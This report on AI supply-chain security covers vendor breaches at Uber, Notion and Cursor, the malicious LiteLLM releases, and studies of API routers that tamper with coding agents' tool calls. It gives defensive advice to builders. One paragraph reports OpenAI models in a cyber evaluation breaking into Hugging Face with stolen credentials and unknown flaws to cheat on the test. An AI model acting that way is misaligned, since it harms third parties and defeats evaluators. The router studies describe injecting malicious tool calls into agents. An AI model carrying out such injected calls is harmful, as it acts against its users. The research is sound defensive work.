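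A builder can shorten this wait by keeping its own record of every file it sends to a supplier, with the date and the customers whose data the file contains. When the first warning arrives, the builder can use the record to list everything the supplier was able to read, and treat all of it as exposed until someone shows otherwise. The list will usually include data that was not exposed, but the builder can start revoking credentials and preparing notices the same day.

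Notion had limited the damage in advance. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts left out the results of tool calls and had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Leaving out tool results would matter a great deal to the kitchenware retailer, because the customer's order record reaches the model as a tool result. Removing labels protects a chat less if someone has typed a name or password into it, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted in.

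### Cursor: from old traces to a tampered extension

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, an online folder it used to share data with the host. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, explains how an attacker got from that folder to the computers of Cursor's users.

1. The attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. It contained traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025.
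2. A few of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into online business tools that Cursor used.
3. Those tools gave the attacker archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. The extension lets programmers use Anthropic's coding agent inside the editor.

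The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users could have received it. Anthropic had not published it, and it never appeared in Open VSX, the registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. The attack was hard for users to notice because they were installing a familiar product from the usual place.

The altered code collected details about the computer, added the attacker's login key and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, the last step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, and the code also contained errors. The victims were therefore protected partly by the good practice of not giving ordinary programs administrator rights, and partly by the attacker's errors. The code still left the login key and some background scripts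 behind, so uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed traces, but that was enough for the attacker to continue. Cursor does not say whose credentials the attacker used to access its business tools.

The attacker never reached the separate system Cursor uses to release its editor, or the keys it uses to sign releases. If the same credentials had opened that system too, the attacker might have been able to alter the editor and send it to far more people. The stolen data contained no prompts or code from users who had switched on Privacy Mode, which keeps their sessions out of training.

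The table compares how each company and its users found out.

| Company | When the attacker read the data | How the company learned | When it told users or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | From the vendor, on 9 October | State filings on 10 November |
| Notion | No date published | From Fireworks, on 2 November (test data) and 6 November (possible customer data) | 9 November |
| Cursor | No date published | From its own monitoring, on an unpublished date | Public notice of the extension on 29 October |

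David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind the incidents at Uber, Notion and Cursor. Uber's dates match the credential misuse that Fireworks found on 6 October. Notion and Cursor have not said which October intrusion exposed their data, and the published accounts do not rule out more than one thief.

### Breaches at other AI suppliers

A builder's data can also leak through suppliers that don't run models for it. In November 2025, attackers breached Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used to measure activity on the website where developers manage their API accounts. The breach exposed limited analytics data about some of those developers, but no chats, API requests, passwords or keys, none of which Mixpanel needed for that work.

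In May 2026, Braintrust, a company that helps builders monitor and test AI systems, discovered that someone had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The account held secrets that customers used to connect to hosted models. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company told its customers to replace their API keys. A retailer that had given Braintrust its key for a model host would have had to replace that key, even though the host had done nothing wrong. It would first have had to remember that Braintrust had a copy.

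During a cyber security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download models. The models had inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test, and they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get in and cheat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, which would have been more dangerous for most builders because they run the models they download.

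The motives in these cases differed, but all of them involved stolen credentials or data that suppliers had stored. A builder can therefore prepare for a supplier's breach without predicting who will attack or why. The companies' accounts show roughly where each of the following practices would have interrupted the attacks, although nobody has tested this.

### Sending less and deleting it sooner

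The surest protection is for the supplier not to have the data. This partly protected Notion and Mixpanel's customers. The retailer can apply the same principle to any large job it gives its host. For example, sorting complaints by cause requires the text of each complaint, but no names, order numbers or addresses. The retailer can remove these before sending the file and keep a private list that links each complaint to its customer.

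Uber's case is harder because, if the vendor's job was to read licences, it needed images with the names and numbers visible. But it needed each image only until it had read it. A rule that deleted each image and its extracted text from the shared store once Uber had copied the result would have left the intruder with only the licences then in progress. This could have sharply reduced the number of victims, though it would not have prevented the intrusion.

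Retention limits would also have weakened the attack on Cursor at its first step. Most of the stolen traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old, and a six-month limit on the shared bucket would have deleted them before the attacker arrived. The attacker could still have continued using any credentials in the remaining traces.

Cursor had a reason to keep the traces, because it was allowed to use them for model training, and old examples can be as useful for that as new ones. The retailer, which wants its traces for disputes, can keep the full traces until the dispute period ends, in a store that only a few of its staff can read. It can give the supplier a trimmed copy with an early deletion date. Common cloud storage services can delete files automatically after a set number of days.

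### Keeping secrets out of traces

Removing the credentials from the traces would have stopped the attacker from using them to get from the shared bucket into Cursor's business tools. The attacker would still have had old coding sessions, which is serious in itself, but would have needed another way into the company.

Secrets get into coding traces easily. A coding agent opens configuration files, runs commands and reads error messages, and any of these can contain a password or an API key. The agent's software sends the text to the model as part of the conversation and then stores the conversation, so a live credential can end up in the record without anyone making an obvious mistake.

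The retailer's assistant keeps the payment credential out of the conversation, but a logging function that stored each outgoing request in full would still record the API key, which is sent in a header. The logging code should therefore save only named fields, such as the customer's message, the model's reply and the amount refunded.

Free text needs a further filter, because customers and programmers can type anything into it. Filters look for the patterns of known API keys and for long random-looking strings, and replace them before the software writes the trace to disk. They miss passwords made of ordinary words and new kinds of key they have not been set up to detect. Even a small number of missed secrets can do harm, as Cursor's figure of one customer in 10,000 shows.

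For that reason, a builder should also scan the traces it has already stored. After the attack, Cursor extended its scanning for secrets to all its code repositories and to other internal data sources. A credential found by scanning has been in storage for some time, and a copy may already exist elsewhere, for example in a supplier's bucket, so the builder has to revoke the credential as well as delete it.

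### Restricting and watching a vendor's credential

Both Uber and Cursor had applied least privilege to some extent. Uber says the stolen credentials did not give access to any of its other systems. Cursor's key gave read-only access to one bucket, so the attacker could not use it to change or delete anything there. Without these limits, the losses could have been much larger.

However, the formal permissions on Cursor's key understated its reach. The key could read a folder containing other credentials, and those opened further systems. To judge what a vendor's credential can do, a builder has to check the contents of the storage it can read as well as its list of permissions.

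Network restrictions might have prevented both thefts. A storage service can be set to accept a key only from listed internet addresses, in this case the vendor's, and would then reject the key if someone used it from anywhere else. Cursor has since expanded such restrictions across its service providers "where possible", which suggests that some providers cannot support them. The restrictions also fail if the intruder works from inside the vendor's network, as the attacker who reached Fireworks' development machines might have been able to do.

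The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire quickly. These would help most when a thief obtains an old credential. They might not have protected Uber, because the intruder read the licences within about a day of the vendor's discovery and may have been able to collect new credentials as the vendor's systems issued them.

The remaining option is to monitor how credentials are used. Delgado recommends alerting staff when valid credentials are used from a new location, to read unusual volumes of data, or to access data that the vendor does not normally need. Suppose the retailer's monitoring supplier reads about 200 new traces a day. A rule could warn someone if the supplier reads more than 1,000 traces in an hour, or any trace older than a week. At Uber, a request for the records of nearly 150,000 people might have triggered such a rule, unless the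 vendor regularly read the whole store.

An alert arrives only when files are already being read, and a script can copy a large folder before anyone responds. Where the vendor's work is predictable, a hard cap is better than an alert. Once the vendor reaches its daily limit, the storage service rejects further requests until a person decides whether to raise it. The cap will sometimes interrupt a legitimate job, which does little harm if the job is classifying old complaints but more if customers are waiting for the result.

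### Disconnecting a supplier

All three companies cut off their vendor, but doing so recovered no data. Disconnecting protects whatever the attacker has not yet taken, so speed matters. Uber disconnected two days after the intruder had read the licences, and Notion did so overnight.

Cursor had a harder task because the attacker had already copied traces containing other credentials. Turning off the vendor's key cut off access to the bucket, but those credentials still worked, so Cursor had to find and revoke them before the attacker used them. It eventually replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were exposed. It also switched off more services than the evidence required, and some product features stopped working for a time.

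Such disruption is easier to accept if the builder has planned for it. Notion could turn off Insights and leave the rest of its product running. The retailer can practise on a quiet morning by revoking the host's key, checking that customers see the contact form instead of the assistant, timing the switch, and restoring service with a new key. A rehearsal often reveals a forgotten program that still depends on the old key, or shows that only one employee has permission to revoke it.

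The exercise should include suppliers that hold data without running the model. For each one, the retailer's one-page inventory should also list which stored files to delete and which features will stop. Before deleting any files, the retailer should save a list of them, which it may need several days later when the supplier's account of the theft changes.

### What certificates and zero-retention terms leave out

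Many customers ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. For this report, an independent auditor assesses the supplier's security controls. It is useful evidence that the controls exist, and for some versions the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. But the report covers only the systems in its scope, which may leave out research machines and the controls of the supplier's own cloud provider. An intruder could therefore follow the route used on 24 October through systems that the auditor never examined.

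The auditor also does not examine the customer's side. Uber set the alert rules for its own store, and Cursor decided which traces to put in the shared bucket. Cursor acknowledges this, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Notion, by contrast, says accurately that its systems were not breached, but its customers had trusted it with their chats, and most had probably never heard of Fireworks.

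Under zero-retention terms, the host promises not to store prompts and replies after processing them. According to 杨, Fireworks applies these terms by default to its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, and has no evidence that prompts or replies leaked from live traffic. If this finding holds, it supports the use of such terms, because an intruder cannot read prompts that the host has not kept.

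But the customers' losses came by other routes. Notion's transcripts were in a dataset for classification, Cursor's traces were in a shared bucket, and Uber's licences were in a store that Uber had built. The retailer could make the same mistake by agreeing zero retention with the host for its assistant and then uploading a year of complaints to it for sorting. The agreement would cover the live chats but not the uploaded file, which might well contain the same conversations.

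After the breach, Fireworks temporarily switched off the self-service tools customers used to upload and download datasets for batch jobs and training. It also moved some training work to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. A builder that wants to use such tools should ask where the host will keep the files, which of the host's staff and suppliers can read them, and when the host will delete them.

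## LiteLLM in March and October 2026: malicious releases of a library that holds model keys

The data stolen through Fireworks was in storage that a supplier held or could read. Attackers can also reach a builder's own machines by hiding malicious code in an update to software the builder has installed. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source program that many builders use as a gateway.

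Model hosts use different request formats. LiteLLM lets a programmer write every request in OpenAI's format and converts it for more than 100 models, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026). Programmers can use LiteLLM as a library inside an application or run it as a separate server that also manages keys and spending for each team. The server stores the real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other hosts in one database, as the Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains.

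Suppose the kitchenware retailer uses one host for its assistant, a second as a fallback and a third to sort complaints. A gateway holds the keys for all three hosts, so a thief who breaks into that one server gets them all, whereas without a gateway each program would need only the key for its own host. Wiz, a cloud security company, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data, so malicious code in one release can reach many keys.

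### March: a security scanner that stole a publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran it in their build system, which automatically tests and packages each version. On 19 March, according to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP used a token stolen three weeks earlier to add malicious code to Trivy. The group changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds, so even projects that specified an old version could receive the malicious code.

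Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe three weaknesses in its build system in *Security Townhall Updates*. The system did not fix which version of the Trivy scanner it used, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there, where Trivy could read them although it did not need them. The attackers obtained the token for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most programmers install Python libraries.

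On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published version 1.82.7 on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. They uploaded both directly, so neither had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its public source code. Dholakia and Jaff report that the main copy of that code stayed clean, so reading it before installing the package would not have revealed the attack.

According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the two versions collected cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. A developer at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident (asadani, 2026, *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack*). A plug-in the developer had installed for the Cursor editor installed LiteLLM, and a mistake in the malicious code then crashed the machine. Without that mistake, the attack could have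 gone unnoticed for longer.

### How long the March versions were available

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that PyPI isolated the packages at 11:25 UTC, after 46,996 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours, and Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about five and a half.

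PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best evidence, because PyPI's staff received the complaints and blocked the files. They measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further installations. Counting from the first upload puts the quarantine at about 13:11.

The shorter figures do not fit the other known times. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the discovery to 11:48, 23 minutes after the supposed quarantine, and PyPI received its first report about ten minutes after the discovery. The longest figure runs until LiteLLM and PyPI finished deleting the files, which they had done by 16:00, but nobody could install the files in the last few hours of that period.

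PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. BestHub's lower count probably covers only part of the period.

These numbers do not measure how many organisations lost credentials, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, puts the reach at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It describes unauthorised access to their systems as a risk, so the figures are not a count of confirmed break-ins.

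The thefts led to further attacks. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through several software projects and found that each stage reused access or methods from the one before. Australian police later charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It separated the build steps, moved releases to a separate repository with strict approval rules, and began replacing permanent publishing tokens with temporary ones. These changes addressed the weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff had identified, but the next attacker got in through an unrelated internal tool.

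Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the file. They recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but did not revoke the master key.

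On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform. The platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' proposals, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted one from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker took this token and gained control of all the company's repositories.

That evening, the attacker made LiteLLM's build system send out the secrets it could read, including tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer access. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of the build runs within minutes. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to hosted models.

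The attacker later proposed a change to the release repository but could not get the necessary approval. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and make the change. The release process then took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang points out that the stricter rule might not have helped, because someone with the owner's token could also have removed it.

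The malicious version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:39 UTC. Seven minutes later, the release process published container images, which are copies of the program packaged with everything it needs to run. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after it appeared. The images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

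Like Fireworks' bulletins, LiteLLM's incident reports changed as the investigation went on. The company first believed the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Two days later it replaced this explanation with Wang's account and left the earlier text online as a record.

### What is known about the harm in October

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what the malicious version took, including cloud and server credentials, secrets from build systems, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the model hosts' keys from the gateway's database.

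*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. The lower rate may mean that more builders had started to control their updates, but it is weak evidence because different organisations made the two counts.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI blocked the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this fitted the pattern of LLMjacking. A builder who learned of the attack at that point but waited until the next day to replace its keys could already have been paying for someone else's use of a model.

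By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, though some victims may not have noticed one and others may have kept quiet. LiteLLM said that customers using its private enterprise release were unaffected. Everyone who installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected machine had to assume that attackers held every credential the machine could reach.

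The table applies five defences to both attacks. The builder can implement the first four, but the last depended mainly on LiteLLM. The results come from the published timelines because nobody has tested these defences in an experiment.

| Defence | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Keeps the malicious versions out unless the builder updates during the attack | The same, if the builder also pins container images |
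| Waiting three days before installing a release | Keeps them out | Keeps the package out, but images need their own rule |
| Checking signatures and build records | Little to check, because LiteLLM did not yet sign releases | Fails, because the signature was valid |
| Isolating the gateway | Limits what the malicious code can take and send | The same |
| Revoking exposed secrets | Possibly prevents the attack, if LiteLLM replaces its token soon after the Trivy compromise | Prevents this route, if LiteLLM revokes the master key in May |

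### Pinning versions by hash

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install. Without a pin, the installer may fetch a newer release each time it runs. A builder who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version would not have received either March version or version 1.107.0 through a routine installation.

Pinning only the version number doesn't determine which file is installed, because PyPI can hold several files for one version. Someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to an old release. Willison quotes a July 2026 announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. Pinning a hash protects newer releases too, because the installer calculates the hash of the file it downloads and refuses any file that doesn't match.

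PyPI advises application builders to keep these hashes in a lock file, which also lists the libraries that their libraries depend on. Listing these indirect dependencies matters because builders may not know they use LiteLLM. BestHub reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM directly and that 88% of them allowed the malicious March versions. The FutureSearch developer also received LiteLLM indirectly, through a plug-in.

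The March attack provides evidence that pinning works. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the official container image escaped the attack because it pinned its dependencies. In October, however, the release process itself produced malicious images and tagged them "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so anyone who pulled "main-stable" during the attack received a malicious image. Builders can avoid this by pulling images by hash.

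A pin protects the builder only until the next update. If an engineer had refreshed the retailer's lock file at noon on 21 October, the tool would have recorded version 1.107.0 and its hash. The malicious file would then have passed the hash check in every later installation.

### Waiting before adopting a release

A builder can avoid updating while a malicious release is available by setting its installer to ignore very recent releases. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. PyPI blocked the March versions within three hours and the October version within two, so even a one-day delay would have kept them all out. Once set, the rule protects every installation without anyone having to recognise an attack.

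Waiting three days before installing a release can help even if everyone does it, because detection does not depend entirely on victims. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan its packages, and in October a security researcher reported the malicious release 27 minutes after it appeared. The March discovery, however, depended on a developer whose computer crashed, so if everyone had waited, the malicious code might have remained undiscovered for those three days. The delay offers no protection against malicious code that stays hidden for longer than three days.

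The installer's setting also applies only to Python packages. A retailer that runs LiteLLM from a container image needs a separate rule, such as copying images into its own registry and waiting three days before using them.

### Delayed updates and late security fixes

Waiting to install a release is risky when it fixes a serious flaw. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks API keys. The developers fixed it in version 1.83.7 and then published an advisory. According to infosecge's *CVE-2026-42208*, an attacker without a valid key could use the flaw to steal the model hosts' keys from the gateway, and the first known exploitation came 36 hours after a public database listed the advisory.

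A builder who responded to the March attack by returning to the previous version and refusing all updates would have left their keys exposed to theft through this flaw. The previous version contained no malicious code, but it did contain the flaw, as did version 1.83.0, the first release from the rebuilt process.

A builder with a three-day delay on updates could have been exposed for less than three days after the advisory. The delay starts when the developers publish a new version, and they published the fix before the advisory, so some or all of the delay could already have passed. But the builder still had to install the update within a day or so of reading the advisory, which an organisation that updates its software once a month would not have done.

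PyPI advises delaying routine updates but not security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools that propose updates, ignore the waiting period for security fixes by default. This is a sensible compromise, since a malicious release will not normally have an advisory. But an intruder with as much access as the one in October might be able to publish a false advisory, so someone should check that other sources describe the same flaw before overriding the delay.

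LiteLLM (2026) argues that the time for patching is getting shorter because attackers can use AI agents to learn immediately from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The company now sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first and publishes them later. Organisations with access to the registry can patch before the fix is public, while everyone else receives it at the same time as the attackers. Builders who rely on the public version therefore have more reason to install urgent fixes on the day they appear.

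The retailer can make this choice less urgent by keeping the gateway off the public internet, so that outsiders cannot connect to it and directly exploit a flaw in how it checks keys. The retailer can then apply the three-day rule to routine releases and have someone read LiteLLM's security notices every working day.

### Build records and signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular signing identity approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A build record, often called provenance, is a signed statement of the process and source code that produced the file. Together they can reveal a package published outside the normal process.

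PyPI recommends that projects use Trusted Publishers, which give an approved build system a short-lived token for each release. PyPI can then also publish a signed record of where the package came from. The attackers uploaded their two versions directly in March, so if LiteLLM had already used this system, its users could have noticed that those versions lacked the usual record. LiteLLM was still planning these measures when Dholakia and Jaff wrote about the attack.

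By October, LiteLLM was signing its releases. The change to the release repository altered which source code went into LiteLLM's own release process, which then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker therefore did not have to forge the signature or copy a signing key. A user who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from LiteLLM's official release system.

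In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. Its signatures now depend on the identity of the release process, so there is no permanent key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) includes instructions for checking that a container image came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. This check would detect an image built elsewhere, but it probably would not have detected the October attack, because the attacker had changed the official workflow.

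A stricter check might have helped. If the build record had named the exact repository and version of the source code, and the retailer's installer had accepted only code from "BerriAI/litellm", the extra hyphen in the attacker's repository name would have made the installation fail. But the record would have to come from a part of the system that the attacker could not change, and someone with full control of the organisation might have found a way to put malicious code in the real repository instead.

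Checking signatures is still worthwhile because it exposes releases by attackers who have stolen only a publishing token. But a valid signature is a poor reason to skip the waiting period, since an intruder who controls the whole release process can produce one.

### Isolating the gateway

An isolated gateway runs on its own machine or in its own container, with only the credentials it needs for its database and model hosts. A malicious release can therefore steal much less from it than from a developer's laptop with LiteLLM installed, which may also hold saved passwords, cloud credentials and keys to several servers.

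Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the October version ran whenever Python started. A program that never used LiteLLM could therefore set off the theft if it shared the same Python installation, which made separation more important. If the retailer had run the refund code and the gateway together, a bad release of the gateway could have stolen the payment token as well.

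The gateway has to use the model hosts' keys, so isolation cannot hide them from it. The retailer can limit the loss by capping spending on each key and using keys that work only for the models it needs. It can also restrict where the gateway may send data. In both attacks, the stolen data went to addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person reading a network log might have overlooked them, but a firewall that allowed connections only to the named model hosts and the retailer's database would have blocked them. The firewall should be outside the gateway's machine so that code running there cannot change it.

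These limits also need to cover the build system, because a malicious package can run there before the gateway is in service. This happened to LiteLLM in March, when a scanner in its build system read the publishing credentials. The step that installs and tests packages should have no access to credentials for publishing the product or reading customer data.

Builders can sometimes do without a package. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the official Python library for models from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of installing that library. A retailer that uses a single host may need only a few lines of its own code instead of a gateway. As it adds hosts, that code takes more work to write and maintain, and a well-isolated gateway becomes the better choice.

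### Revoking an exposed secret

A key still works after it is removed from a public page. Automated programs search GitHub for new secrets, and anyone who copied the file before the key was removed still has it. GitHub may also keep an overwritten version at its old address, and Wang's report links to the original file. LiteLLM should have treated the key as stolen from the moment it became public.

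It is safest to revoke the key before cleaning up the page. If this interrupts a service, the builder can usually restore it with a new key in minutes. Someone should then try the old key to confirm that it no longer works. This test would have taken LiteLLM very little time in May, when staff had recognised the danger but had not fully dealt with it.

As with Cursor's storage key, the damage depended on what else the exposed key gave access to. A token that only let the tool propose changes in a few repositories would have limited the damage if somebody had used the key within the first hour.

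Revocation was harder in March because LiteLLM did not know that someone had stolen its publishing token. But five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the first malicious version of LiteLLM. A project that had run Trivy during that time could have replaced every credential the scanner could read, without waiting for evidence of theft. The retailer should do the same whenever it learns of a malicious release in its own build system.

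After the October attack, LiteLLM set out to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it did not think the attacker had reached. A builder who had installed version 1.107.0 had a similar task and only a few hours to do it. The retailer should first replace its keys for the model hosts and any cloud credentials, because the attacker was already trying stolen cloud credentials that afternoon. It should do this from a different machine, since malicious code still running on the gateway could read the new keys.

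## A study of 428 API routers: intermediaries that can read and change a model's replies

Customers send their requests to a router and act on the replies it returns, so its operator has access to both without breaking into a company, which the attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM releases had to do to reach the keys that pass through a gateway.

In a study published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

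### The test and its results

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed summary of the study, describes how the researchers tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no real damage. While the agent worked on ordinary programming tasks, the sandbox ran every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent then sorted the suspicious runs into harmless changes, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

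The researchers also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys planted only to detect whether someone uses them. Some gave access to Amazon cloud accounts that the researchers controlled, and one gave access to a small amount of cryptocurrency.

The study counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. It counted a router as touching an Amazon credential only if activity from that credential later appeared in the account.

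| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Touched a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Spent the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, about 2%, altered tool calls. Two of the free ones did so only in certain circumstances, so a customer who tried them briefly would have seen normal service. The researchers may have missed others for the same reason, so nine is a minimum. Credential theft was more common, at about 4% of the free routers. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50.

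One of the 28 paid routers tampered with replies, so paying for a router does not guarantee protection against tampering. The paid routers look no safer than the others in this respect, but one case is too few to compare the two groups.

The thief may be a company other than the router's operator, because many routers buy their access from other routers. In one example from the summary, a request passes through four companies, all of which can read it, and the customer chooses only the first. A retailer that vets its router therefore also needs to ask where the router sends its requests.

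### Leaked keys and decoy relays

Two further experiments showed how strangers' traffic reaches people who should not have it. In the first, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key for 100 million tokens of traffic, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether those people were router operators.

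In the second, they set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then built the decoys into working routes, which carried about 2 billion tokens. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

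In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the decoys could have run commands on those users' computers by changing a reply. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers, but a criminal could have set up the same decoys. The users had probably never heard of the relays their sessions passed through.

These experiments give a second reason to cap spending on each API key and revoke leaked keys quickly. Through a stolen key, strangers' private data can end up in an account that the thief or the owner can monitor.

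### What the sample says about established services

The 428 routers came from the cheap end of the market. Most were from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones mainly ran two open-source programs. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Its 2% figure is therefore not an estimate for a company such as OpenRouter, which is widely used by businesses. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites a panel of spending by more than 70,000 businesses in which roughly half of the buyers in this category used OpenRouter.

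In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that an American or British builder might find more easily. The routers had English-language sites and accepted a credit card or PayPal. The researchers sent harmless requests for code and set-up instructions, and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies.

This is only mildly reassuring, because if 2% of all routers tampered with replies, a sample of 20 would miss them all about two times in three. The requests also contained no secrets and were not part of long conversations, so they may not have tempted an attacker.

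Wu and colleagues did find two other kinds of interference. In one, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The official APIs never did this. All 30 calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and 24 of them came from one router. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The cause could be a fault in the router, a setting that had no effect on the model, or deliberate editing.

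Five routers also reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. On one question, the official API counted 36 tokens and three routers reported about 4,400. The routers may have added their own hidden instructions to the request or counted tokens differently. One of the five charged the customer for the extra tokens. The researchers could not check the bills of the other four.

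The best evidence on OpenRouter itself concerns the AI providers behind it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets, and that attackers later used some of the secrets that had passed through three AI providers. Dragos had requested zero data retention for some of the prompts. OpenRouter removed three providers.

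Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, points out that this happened without a breach of OpenRouter. The router passed the requests to hosts that had promised not to keep them, and some kept them anyway. Rašić advises customers to vet individual hosts and restrict the router to those they approve. The retailer should do this even if it trusts the router, because the router may by default choose whichever host is cheapest at that moment.

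### What coding agents do with an altered reply

Liu and colleagues also built a test router that altered replies and connected four agent programs to it, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply was the one the model had produced. The test showed that altered tool calls reach the agent in a valid form, but permission prompts might still have stopped them.

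In July 2026, Fu and colleagues measured whether the agents carried out such calls. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 each for malicious commands, faulty code, data theft and supply-chain attacks. They recorded normal sessions on three real programming tasks, replayed the model's replies, and inserted one harmful call at a random point in each run. Testing each of the 400 calls on all three tasks gave 1,200 runs per condition.

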